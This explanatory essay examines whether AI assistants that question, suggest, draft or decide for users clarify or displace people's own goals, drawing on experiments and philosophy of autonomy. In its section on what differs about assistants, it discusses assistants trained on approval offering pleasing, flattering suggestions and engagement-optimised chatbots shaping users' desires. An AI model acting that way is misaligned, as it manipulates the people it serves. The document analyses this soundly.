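# How Reliance on AI Assistance Affects the Way People Form Goals and Preferences

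## What the question asks and how it can be tested

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. People use assistants to draft emails and fix code, but also to think through personal questions, such as which job to take, whether to move, or what to aim for in the coming year. Users may start these personal conversations without a settled goal and form one as they go, partly under the assistant's influence. Some researchers expect this to help people find out what they want. Others expect reliance, the habit of letting an assistant do part of the judging, wording or choosing, to weaken people's ability to work it out.

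### A job offer in another city

An employer offers Dana a better-paid job in another city, but her partner, Luis, wants to stay. She has until Friday to answer, and she describes the situation to an AI assistant. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) introduces its experiment with a case like this because the choice sets personal advancement against commitment to someone close.

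Several things about Dana could change during the evening, and they can change separately.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. Dana at first prefers to stay. Suppose the assistant prompts her to check the contract and she discovers that she could work from home two weeks a month. She now prefers to take the job. Her ranking changed because she learned a fact about one option, but she cares about her career and about Luis as much as before.

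A goal is an outcome that a person has adopted and intends to work towards. Dana might end the chat with a new goal, such as a promotion at her present firm by next summer, without any change in her preference for staying or her sense of what matters.

A value is a general standard of what matters, which a person applies across many situations. Most people hold many values at once, so psychologists usually study value priorities, which are the weights a person reports giving each value relative to the others at a given moment. If the conversation dwells on career for half an hour, Dana may come out of it giving achievement more weight relative to closeness than before. She may still prefer to stay, and she may have adopted no new goal. The shift would show only in a decision where her options were more evenly matched. Rahman and colleagues add that a person's overall ordering of values changes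 slowly, over years, while the weights active in a particular judgment respond to context. A shift from one evening could therefore fade within days, though a contract Dana signed that evening would remain in effect.

### Four kinds of help

How much an assistant can affect the way people form goals and preferences presumably depends on how much of that work it takes over. It can ask questions, make suggestions, write drafts or make decisions, in rising order of its share of the work.

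When the assistant asks questions, Dana supplies all the content. She writes that she keeps going round in circles. The assistant asks what an ordinary Tuesday would look like in each city, and she describes both.

Suggesting gives Dana ideas she did not have. When she asks whether she has options besides yes and no, the assistant lists a later start date, a six-month trial during which the couple keep their flat, and asking her present employer to match the salary. The trial had not occurred to her, and she still has to judge whether she wants it.

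In drafting, the assistant puts the goal into words. Dana pastes in a page of notes about the past year and asks for a goal she can stick to. The assistant writes that by 30 June she will have moved, finished her probation and spent two weekends of every month with Luis, and she copies this into her calendar. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusually pure form of this help. A model wrote three complete goals from each participant's written reflection on the past year, and the participant retyped them word for word.

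The most extensive form of help is deciding for the user. Dana asks what she should do, and the assistant tells her to take the job because the higher salary will compound over a career and Luis can look for work there. If she follows the advice, she has let the assistant weigh her career against her relationship.

Both real conversations and the assistants in experiments shift from one kind to another. Rahman and colleagues instructed their assistant to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommends anything, but every conversation opened with a request for the main considerations. The model had to supply them, which puts it somewhere between questioning and suggesting. It also had to choose which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each, so even an assistant that recommends nothing can sway a decision.

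### Two hypotheses

The clarifying hypothesis is that people often arrive with wishes too vague to act on, and that dialogue makes them definite. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) suggests that a guided conversation can bring out a person's values and priorities, so that her goals rest on her own reasons. Questions about vague wording and dates can also turn a broad intention into a target. For example, Dana says she wants "more from work". After some questions, she realizes that she wants to manage people, which her current firm could offer her. Good human coaches do the same, but they are expensive and mostly work with managers and executives.

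The displacement hypothesis assumes that people come to want something by working a decision through. Chi and colleagues treat drafting as cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task demands. They worry about offloading when it involves goals, because the user may hand over the reflection through which she would have come to know her goal and commit to it. They do not think offloading is harmful in general.

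In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that it is not enough to ask how well an assistant advances its user's stated goal. Assistance ordinarily presupposes a task, preference, or life plan to assist with, but in a large decision these are still forming. Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person confronts a life-changing choice as her own, and drifting, in which she enters a future through inertia or procedural momentum. Dana could appear to be opting because she has a ranked list and a tidy plan, even while she is drifting.

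There are two claims here. One is that Dana may hold her present goal only weakly. The other is about her ability to decide next time, and it needs different evidence because she could end up with a goal that suits her perfectly and still be worse at finding the next one alone.

Not every lost skill counts as damage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compare harmless losses to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after GPS arrived. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately, sense what matters to them, or act on it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) similarly distinguishes rational delegation from dependence that feels like a preference for help. Delegation is rational, in that paper's account, if the person could still manage unaided or knows accurately what they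 have traded away. The fact that Dana likes asking an assistant is therefore not evidence for either hypothesis.

Both could be true, of different kinds of help or of different people, but they lead to different expectations about a given conversation. If the conversation clarified what Dana wants, she should be able to explain her choice with the chat closed and still stand by it a week later. If it displaced her own thinking, her goal may be better worded, but she may care less about it.

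### Measures that stand in for what a person wanted

Researchers cannot directly observe what a person wanted before consulting an AI, and the person may not have had a settled preference. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, but people's authentic values seldom appear in a transcript. They therefore rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and mostly did not determine whether the distortion had happened. Experimenters can question participants, but they still measure only a proxy for what those participants want.

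Felt clarity is the most direct measure. The Decisional Conflict Scale, a medical research questionnaire described in *Factors influencing decision regret regarding placement of a PEG among substitute decision-makers*, includes a part on whether people feel clear about their values. Chi and colleagues used "clarity" to mean whether participants knew what each goal specifically required. Dana could know exactly what a drafted goal requires and have no idea whether it suits her. A feeling of clarity can also come as easily from a confident recommendation as from thought.

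Psychological ownership of a goal is the feeling that it is "mine". Chi and colleagues measured it with four statements, including "I feel like these are *my* goals". This measure bears directly on what the displacement hypothesis predicts people will lose. But someone may score low just because she watched a computer write her goals, even if she wants to achieve them, and people can feel complete ownership of an ambition they absorbed from their parents.

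Self-concordance is how far a person pursues a goal from her own interests and values and not from pressure. Schimpf and colleagues had participants rate four kinds of reason for each goal from 1 to 5: intrinsic (she enjoys it), identified (she believes in it), introjected (she would feel guilty otherwise) and external (somebody else wants it or will reward it). The score is

(intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external),

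which runs from −8 to +8. If Dana rates the move 4, 4, 2 and 3, she scores 3. The measure can pick up a case that ownership misses, in which Dana wrote the goal herself and pursues it to placate her father. It depends, though, on her knowing her own reasons. If the assistant had talked her into believing that career matters most to her, she would report the belief as her own and score high.

For value priorities, Rahman and colleagues used a questionnaire of short portraits of people, which respondents rate from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). They subtracted each respondent's average rating, so that a person who rates everything highly does not appear to value everything more. They then calculated

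personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10,

where OC is openness to change, SE self-enhancement (achievement and power), CO conservation (security and tradition) and ST self-transcendence (concern for others). The multipliers are the numbers of portraits behind each score, and zero means equal weight on personal and social values. Because the portraits mention neither the assistant nor the decision, the method can detect an influence that the respondent never noticed. It is relative by construction, however. Dana's social score must fall if her personal score rises, even if she cares about Luis as much as ever. Nor can the number distinguish a push towards career from a belated admission of how much her career means to her.

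Acting on a goal takes effort, so people are less likely to do it out of politeness than to give a favourable rating. Two weeks after the goal-setting session, Chi and colleagues asked participants whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal. Schimpf and colleagues asked how much progress people felt they had made. Both studies relied on self-report. A larger problem is that people can act on goals that do not suit them. Dana might sign a lease because she expects the chatbot to check on her. Schimpf and colleagues attribute their chatbot's advantage over a written exercise mainly to users feeling answerable to it. Abandoning a goal after a week's thought can also be a sign of clarity.

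Later regret comes closest to the person's own judgment of her decision. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on fertility decisions around cancer treatment, distinguishes regret that comes from self-blame for deciding badly from regret that comes from learning that another choice would have turned out better. If Dana regrets the move because her new employer went bankrupt, her regret has little to do with how she decided. Regret also changes over time. Sharma and colleagues count remarks such as "it wasn't me", from users who had sent messages that an assistant wrote, as signs of actual harm. They warn that the absence of such remarks proves little, since people who feel regret may never return to the chat to mention it. If the conversation changed Dana's values, she will judge the outcome by her new values and may feel no regret.

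### How to read the experiments

Suppose a survey finds that people who let AI assistants draft their goals are less committed to those goals. Drafting may have lowered their commitment, or uncommitted people may be the ones who ask for drafts. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different kinds of help. The groups then differ beforehand only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the help if it is too large to be due to chance.

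An experiment's comparison group determines what it tests. Schimpf and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a written questionnaire on similar topics, or no support. Comparing the chatbot with no support tests the combined effect of conversation and reflection, while comparing it with the questionnaire comes closer to testing the effect of conversation alone. Dropout can undo some of the protection that random assignment gives against differences between the groups. In that study, 84 people abandoned the first session, and 53 of them were in the questionnaire group, which had to stay for at least twenty minutes.

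Researchers who preregister a study publicly post their design and analysis plan before they see any outcomes, then report every analysis they planned (*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*). This field uses six stand-in measures, and without preregistration a team could measure all six and report only the one that changed. Preregistration also keeps wrong predictions on the record. Chi and colleagues, for example, had expected drafted goals to leave people at least as confident of success, but found that they left people less confident. Preregistration guarantees less than its advocates hoped, however. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects among the preregistered ones.

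An effect size measures how big a difference is. The most common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If one group averages 5.5 on a seven-point scale, the other averages 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these labels arbitrary and gives the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicide with a d of only 0.1.

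A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. A high p-value does not show that there is no effect. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, recommend separately testing whether the effect is too small to matter before concluding that there is none.

Researchers use mediation analysis to try to explain why a treatment worked. Chi and colleagues, for example, argue that writing one's own goals leads to more action partly because it makes people feel more ownership of those goals. Researchers usually estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome (c), estimate it again while holding the proposed mediator (here, ownership) constant (c′), and attribute the difference, c − c′, to the mediator.

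Random assignment prevents confounding from biasing the estimate of c, but not the estimate of c′. *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains why with an example. Suppose a university randomly gives some classes weekly quizzes, and the quizzes make students study more. Now take two students who both studied 28 hours, one with quizzes and one without. The student without quizzes studied that much unprompted, so she probably likes mathematics more, and she may well do better in the exam for that reason. Holding study time constant therefore makes the direct effect of the quizzes look too small and their effect through study time look too large.

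The same can happen with goals. Among people with equal ownership scores, those who received drafted goals reached that score despite the draft, so they were probably keener to begin with. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) prove more generally, in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, that randomising the treatment alone cannot identify the mechanism. In their simple case, where the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no, it cannot even establish whether the mediated effect is positive or negative without assumptions that the experiment does not test.

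Their remedy is to run a second experiment alongside the first that randomises the mediator as well. This is hard to do with ownership, because researchers can't assign a feeling. They could encourage it, perhaps by having some participants edit their drafts, but editing might also help people remember the goal, and memory could then explain the extra action. Chi and colleagues measured ownership before anyone could act, so acting can't have produced the feeling, but a prior eagerness to change could have produced both. Their experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that authorship affected what people reported doing than that ownership was the reason.

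## When a preference counts as one's own

Philosophers who write about personal autonomy, roughly the ability to govern one's own life, ask what makes a preference a person's own, whether or not it feels that way to her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), John Christman divides the conditions they propose into authenticity conditions, which concern whether her desires and values are her own, and competency conditions, which concern whether she can reason, control herself and avoid deceiving herself. An AI assistant could affect whether a person meets either kind of condition.

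To compare the accounts, suppose that while Dana is asking about the job offer, the assistant suggests that she leave her industry and train as a schoolteacher, which she had never considered. After thinking about it for a week, she sincerely wants to teach. Is that goal her own?

### Standing behind a desire

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, builds his account on people's ability to step back from their desires and approve or disapprove of them. His earlier work compares two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. The first wishes the craving did not move him. The second, the willing addict, is content that it does, so only he endorses the desire he acts on. The craving is a first-order desire, and each addict's attitude towards it is a second-order desire.

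Frankfurt argues that a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to act. She first has to decide whether to identify with it or disown it. He imagines a father who feels a sudden urge to kill the son he loves. The father has not even a weak reason to act on the urge, because he rejects it completely. For Frankfurt, it makes no difference where a desire came from. Aristotle held that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them, whereas Frankfurt thinks they become responsible by identifying with some of their attitudes now.

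Dana's wish to teach is therefore her own if she identifies with it. This standard is easy to meet, because Frankfurt thinks that identification usually happens without effort or notice, and he counts weary resignation as well as approval. If the assistant had told Dana to teach and she had gone along with it, the goal would be just as much hers. Frankfurt was stricter in 1971. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he says that a person exercises free will by making what moves her match what she wants to move her. She feels the lack of that freedom if she realizes that the match is "only a happy chance".

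But an assistant can influence approval as easily as desire. Suppose it had spent the evening telling Dana that public service is the finest motive anyone can have. She now wants to teach and approves of wanting to, but both attitudes came from the same conversation. She could ask whether she approves of her approval, but that further approval would need its own test, and so on without end. The word "identify" also causes difficulty, as Christman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If it means acknowledging something as part of oneself, then people identify even with addictions they hate. If it means approving, then Dana's impatience, which she dislikes, is not really hers, even though everyone rightly blames her for it.

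### How the desire arose

One way to stop the regress is to look at the desire's history. Brainwashers could give a person a coherent set of wants and keep it coherent for the rest of her life, as Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out, so harmony among her present attitudes proves little. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposes. Applied to Dana, they are:

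1. She did not resist the development of her wish to teach when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Dana can scroll back through the chat and see how she came to her goal. She complained that nobody at work ever learned anything from her, and the assistant mentioned teaching. She has no objection to that, so the goal is her own. Now suppose that the company behind the assistant earned a fee for everyone it steered towards a teacher-training course. If Dana would have resisted on learning this, the goal fails the test, however much she likes it. In practice, the test is hard for her to apply because the chat shows her what the assistant wrote but not why. She may be unable to examine the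 part of the process that she would object to. A friend's motives can be hidden too, but she has had years to get to know her friend.

Christman's account is more favorable to assistants in two other respects. He requires that people be able to reflect on their motives, and adds that someone who needs therapy to do this needs it to be autonomous. An assistant that asks good questions might help some people in the same way. This matters because accounts based on reflection seem to require more self-knowledge than most people have, as Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. He also argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices made that way. If Dana knowingly decides to let the assistant choose her career, the choice still expresses her autonomy.

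Some philosophers reject that conclusion because they think a person living under someone else's authority is not autonomous, even if she entered the arrangement freely. But this implies that a nun who took a considered vow of obedience is not autonomous either, so their theory is not neutral between ways of life.

Alfred Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) argues from more extreme cases, such as that of an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. Frankfurt would hold her responsible if the new values fit together and she is wholeheartedly behind them, but Mele would not. He thinks people are not responsible for an action when three conditions all hold: their old values, for which they were responsible, ruled out even wanting to do it; recent manipulation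 that they did not consent to changed those values suddenly and radically; and nothing that remains of the old values could help them act otherwise.

Dana does not come close to meeting these conditions. Nothing in her old values excluded teaching, she asked for suggestions, and her reasons for staying in her industry still matter to her. Mele also does not require a person's values to have the right kind of history. He imagines Athena, a woman who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them, and he thinks those values could be her own. By the same reasoning, a goal that Dana acquired last Tuesday is not suspect just because it is new. But Mele's condition concerns moral responsibility and sudden reversals, so it hardly applies to an assistant that shifts someone's priorities slightly every evening for a year.

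Other philosophers think the emphasis on history is a mistake. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility. Mikhail Valdman proposes that a desire becomes autonomous when the person decides, after deliberating, that it is worth keeping and acting on, wherever it came from. *Autonomy and History* objects that many autonomous desires have neither a proper origin nor any such decision behind them. The objection seems right about a taste for tea, but Valdman's standard is more plausible for a desire to change careers, where it is reasonable to expect a week's deliberation.

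Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, described how a person's preferences can be distorted without anyone manipulating her. In what he calls adaptive preference formation, her wants adjust to what she can get, through a process she neither chooses nor notices. The fox in the fable, for example, cannot reach the grapes and so decides that they are sour. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want what she can have. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while adaptive preference formation does not.

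The question for Dana is whether she would still want to teach if Luis agreed to move, since she may have lost interest in the better-paid job only because he refused. An assistant that tries to console her could make this worse by giving her reasons to think corporate careers are hollow. It could also help by telling her about the six-month trial, because she would have less reason to adjust her preferences if she had more options than she thought.

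### Doing the choosing

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill cares less about where a plan of life comes from than about how the person chooses it. She has to observe, reason about consequences, gather material for the decision, judge between options and hold to her choice. Like muscles, Mill says, these abilities improve "only by being used". He concedes that someone could stay on a good path without using any of them, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

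Mill writes about custom rather than advisers, but the parallel is close because a language model learns from what large numbers of people have written. He treats custom as evidence of what other people's experience has taught them, and gives three reasons for not simply following it. First, their experience may have been narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, they may have read it correctly, but what they learned may not suit Dana. Third, even if a custom is good and suits her, following it merely because it is the custom gives her no practice in judging or in wanting what is best. This third reason applies no matter how good the assistant becomes.

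Dana's plan to teach can be her own even if she did not come up with the idea. Mill thinks that most original ideas come from a few people and that anyone else can follow them "with his eyes open". Dana has chosen her plan in Mill's sense if she spends her week reading about the work and talking to teachers, but not if she just pastes the assistant's plan into her calendar. Mill also observes that a man cannot get a coat that fits unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that finding a life that fits him is no easier.

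The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen similarly describes some people as buying their values "off the rack". *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) opens with a relative's long-planned European holiday with two friends who wore step-counting wristbands. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning. It dominates because it is crisp, and so easier to reason with and to justify to other people. In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he extends the idea to values that are still developing, as Dana's are.

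Suppose the assistant drafts Dana's new goal as "complete 120 hours of classroom volunteering by 30 June". A vaguer wish to be useful to particular young people drew her to teaching. If by April she turns down a struggling pupil who wants help after school, because those hours do not count, the target has captured her values, in Nguyen's sense. He excludes cases in which people use an outside measure as a rough guide and adjust it in light of their own richer values, so Dana's values are not captured if she notices the problem and changes the target. He is concerned about people who outsource the continuing work of putting their values into words, and so stop correcting those words against experience.

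Because the drafted goal is precise, it is likely to replace the wish behind it. However, Nguyen's main examples are institutional metrics such as citation rates and school rankings. No institution enforces an assistant's draft, so Dana can discard it more easily than a student can ignore her grades.

### Wanting what one does not yet understand

So far Dana has been able to consult her own reaction to the idea of teaching. In her 2014 book on transformative experience, L. A. Paul argues that this reaction is a poor guide for some choices. Her central example is becoming a parent. A person cannot know what parenthood will be like for her until she becomes a parent, and becoming one may change what she cares about most.

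Under standard decision theory, Dana would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. An assistant can help with the probabilities, for instance by finding out how many new teachers leave within a few years. But it cannot tell her how much to value a life when she does not know what living it would be like. It is also unclear whether her present or future preferences should count, since ten years of teaching may change them. The assistant could report that most people like her were glad they changed careers, but Paul argues that if Dana decides on such figures alone, she sets aside her own point of view in a choice about her own life. Paul suggests that Dana instead ask whether she wants to discover what she would become.

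That seems too strict for a career change, which is a milder case than parenthood. Dana can spend a week in a school. She can also use other people's reports as evidence, as Mill would, while still making the decision herself. Paul's argument still shows why no adviser, human or artificial, can look up what Dana will want.

Agnes Callard, in her 2018 book on aspiration, describes a slower change. A student enrols in a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which bores her. She cannot fully explain why she is there, because a person can grasp the full reason only once she loves the music. She knows that she only partly understands the value she is working towards. Callard thinks this is rational, and that people can help create their own values this way.

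On this account, Dana's goal is still becoming her own. Her wish to teach begins an attempt to see what is worthwhile in teaching, and it becomes fully hers through practice. If she asks an adviser what she will want, she treats as settled something that depends partly on her own future effort. The adviser can also describe the value of teaching only in terms she already understands. He can still act as a mentor by setting exercises, pointing out what a good lesson achieves, and telling her to persist when she is bored. An AI assistant could do some of this too.

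### Parents, friends and books

One objection to this worry is that Dana's existing preferences came from her parents, friends, school and the books she happened to read. If those preferences are hers, one that an assistant suggested could be hers too.

The premise is true, and the philosophers who stress a desire's history accept it. Christman begins from the observation that nobody is self-made. Defenders of relational accounts of autonomy, many of them feminist philosophers, go further and hold that people become capable of governing themselves only through relationships with others. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes the self as a continuing process in which preferences arise from dealings with family, colleagues and tools. This fits psychological evidence that people often construct preferences while choosing. Technology can also help make autonomy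 possible. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) cites the philosopher Joel Anderson's comparison with disability, in which buildings, devices and other people provide the "scaffolding" for an autonomous life.

So the objection shows that a goal can be Dana's own even if an assistant thought of it. It does not show that every influence is equally good, and people don't believe that about parents and friends either. A father who threatens to disown his daughter unless she studies law influences her differently from one who takes her to watch a trial. On a relational view, she must remain able to question, disagree and leave the relationship. Some theorists add that she must trust her own judgment. On their view, an assistant that gave Dana excellent goals would still damage her autonomy if it convinced her that she could not have found them herself.

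An upbringing can pass Christman's test even though a small child cannot reflect on how she is acquiring her religion. The condition is whether she would resist the process if she attended to it, and she can attend to it as an adult. The comparison with upbringing favours the assistant in one respect, because Dana already had values with which to judge its suggestions when she started using it, and she could not judge her parents' teaching that way as a small child.

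### What might be different about an assistant

If influence itself is not the problem, special concern about AI assistants has to be based on how they differ from parents, friends and books.

A single AI system may advise millions of people, which is a reason to worry about a society's range of goals but not to doubt that a particular goal belongs to the person who has it. Dana's wish to teach is no less hers if the assistant made the same suggestion to thousands of other people that week. Mill already complained that his contemporaries "read the same things" and aimed their hopes and fears at the same objects. He thought that people need to see lives unlike their own in order to develop, and a society in which everyone receives similar advice offers fewer of them. An assistant's advice need not be similar for everyone, because it can respond to the details of Dana's life, whereas a bestselling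 self-help book is identical for every reader. Schiller and colleagues still expect the assistant's output to tend towards an average.

Training on user approval is a stronger candidate for a difficulty specific to AI. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to give answers that please. Friends also flatter, and publishers print what sells, but training on approval can make Frankfurt's and Christman's tests less reliable. Frankfurt asks whether Dana endorses the goal, and Christman asks whether she would resist it on reflection. If training has selected for suggestions that users readily approve of, her approval is weaker evidence that a suggestion suits her, because she would be more likely to approve of it even if it didn't.

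This does not make Dana's approval worthless. A good friend also suggests things she will approve of, because they suit her. But some suggestions please her in the moment even though she would reject them after a month's thought, and a training process that collects ratings straight after an answer cannot distinguish these from suggestions that suit her. Schiller and colleagues raise a related concern about companion chatbots that developers optimise for engagement, which could keep trying out new ways to hold a user's interest. They acknowledge that public relations firms have tried to shape desires for decades, but say that a chatbot, unlike those firms, can tailor its attempts to one person and needs no staff to produce them. The same difference applies to any assistant whose training rewards immediate approval or time spent.

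An assistant's constant availability is also a real difference, though a smaller one, since a diary cannot answer and a friend is not always free. Dana used to have an hour on the train when nobody could tell her what to think about the job. With an assistant on her phone, she can ask before she has formed any view. That does not make the resulting goal someone else's, but it gives her less of the practice that Mill thought people need. She has more control over this difference than over the others, since she can wait until she gets home to ask.

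### Taking over the steps in between

*The Intercepted Self* combines several of these concerns. Schiller and colleagues claim that assistants increasingly anticipate what people are about to do, and so take over steps through which a self forms. They trace this in what a person produces, the context in which she acts, and how she relates to herself.

Dana's deliberate choices shape what she writes, and so do habits she is barely aware of. A few prompts to an AI can replace most of these choices and habits. An assistant with access to her phone could also tell her when to leave for a meeting, so she would not have to check her calendar, search her email for the address or plan a route. Schiller and colleagues grant that this would spare her distractions, but they think she would also lose some practical understanding of how the parts of her day connect.

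There is evidence that behaviour shapes preferences as well as the other way round, so an assistant that runs errands for Dana also affects what she will come to want. Schiller and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. An assistant that predicts her accurately might keep catering to her existing preferences until she finds it hard to realize that she wants something different, a condition they call the "essentialist self 2.0". Such an assistant would never have mentioned teaching to Dana. Alternatively, an assistant might exploit the changeability of her preferences and keep altering what it offers so that she stays engaged. They also ask whether she could fully own a plan that an assistant had predicted correctly, or whether she would blame the machine if the plan went wrong.

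The best reply to Schiller and colleagues draws on their own view of the self. If people become who they are through their dealings with tools and with one another, there was never a sequence of steps free of outside influence to protect. Schiller and colleagues recall Plato's story of King Thamus, who feared that writing would ruin people's memories. People did hand over part of the work of remembering to writing, and gained much of what they now call knowledge. Some philosophers even count a notebook as part of its owner's mind. Human secretaries have also managed other people's diaries for generations without eroding their employers' selves. Schiller and colleagues answer that a secretary has a position of her own in the world, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user. That difference is real, because a secretary can object to a foolish plan and her employer will know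 the objection is hers. But it has no bearing on whether looking up an address forms anyone's character.

The reply succeeds against the general claim that skipping steps diminishes the self, but not against the narrower claim that a person discovers what she wants during some steps and not others. If Dana visits a school and finds that she dreads the staff room, she has learned something that no summary of her messages contained. If an assistant confidently tells her that she would love teaching, she may skip the visit. Schiller and colleagues offer no way to tell which steps matter in this way, and they call for empirical research alongside their conceptual argument.

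### Verdicts on the four kinds of help

Most of these philosophers did not write about AI assistants, so the table applies their conditions to Dana's case, assuming that she sincerely accepts the resulting goal and that nobody has deceived her. The results are largely the same for questions and suggestions but differ for drafting and deciding, because some of the conditions concern only Dana's attitude to the finished goal, while others concern the work she did to reach it.

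| Account | Questioning | Suggesting | Drafting | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill: exercising choice | Her own, and good practice | Her own if she examines the idea | Doubtful if she copies it unexamined | Not her choice, even if the plan is good |
| Frankfurt: standing behind the desire | Her own | Her own | Her own | Her own, even if she accepts it with resignation |
| Christman: not resisting how it arose | Her own, and may reveal hidden motives | Her own if she would accept the reasons behind the suggestion | The same, including the reasons for the wording | Her own if she knowingly chose to delegate |
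| Mele: no radical manipulation | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection unless it suddenly overturns her values without consent |
| Elster: not merely adapting to limits | Can expose sour grapes | Can prevent them by adding options | Risky if the wording makes a virtue of lacking options | Risky if the advice talks her out of what she cannot have |
| Relational accounts: supportive relationships | Her own, and may strengthen her judgment | Her own if she can freely disagree | Her own if she feels able to rewrite it | Doubtful if she stops trusting herself |
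| Nguyen: avoiding value capture | Little risk | Little risk unless scores accompany the options | Greatest risk, unless she keeps revising the wording | Risky if she also adopts the assistant's criterion |
| Paul: choosing to discover a new self | Helps, but cannot reveal what the new life is like | Her own if she wants to find out | The same | Not her own if she defers to data about other people |
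| Callard: working towards a value | Can help her begin | A beginning | Hers only as she comes to see the point | Hers only if she later does that work |

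## How choosing and explaining shape what people want

The philosophers' tests are about whether Dana stands behind her wish to teach, or how she came by it. Both kinds of test presuppose that she already has the wish. Psychologists have found that people often work out a preference only when somebody asks for it, so the way of asking affects the answer. They call this a constructed preference. Most of their experiments are older than chatbots and concern snacks, posters and small bets, but they give some idea of what people might gain or lose when an assistant takes over part of working out what they want.

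### Two bets and two questions

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The big-prize bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet comes to 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the big-prize bet comes to 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

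The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with a fixed ranking should ask more for the bet they chose. The students picked the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the big-prize bet. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they picked the safe bet.

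Carelessness would produce mistakes in both directions, but when students chose the big-prize bet, they put a higher price on the safe bet only about 6% of the time. They also reported preferring the safe bet just as strongly in the pairs where they later reversed themselves as in the others, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, so the prize influences the price most. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, fits this account. The size of the prize affected only the prices people set, while the size of the possible loss affected only their choices.

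Reversals became less common with real money and careful instructions, but they did not disappear. Fourteen men played the bets on a roulette wheel after stating each choice and each price three times, and they still reversed in 56% of the pairs where they had chosen the safe bet. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safe bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the other bet at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

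The researchers had matched the bets closely, so these results do not suggest that a question could reverse a strong preference. But people tend to ask for help when their options are close. If the assistant asks Dana how much extra pay would persuade her to move, she has to start from money, which she wouldn't have to do if it asked which of the two lives she would rather have. She might rank the job differently depending on the question, and she would have no reason to suspect this unless she had answered both.

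### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing may also change how much people like the options. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, they rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. The standard explanation was that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, at having given up something attractive for something imperfect, and relieve it by deciding they preferred their choice all along. Researchers reproduced the result many times over the next fifty years.

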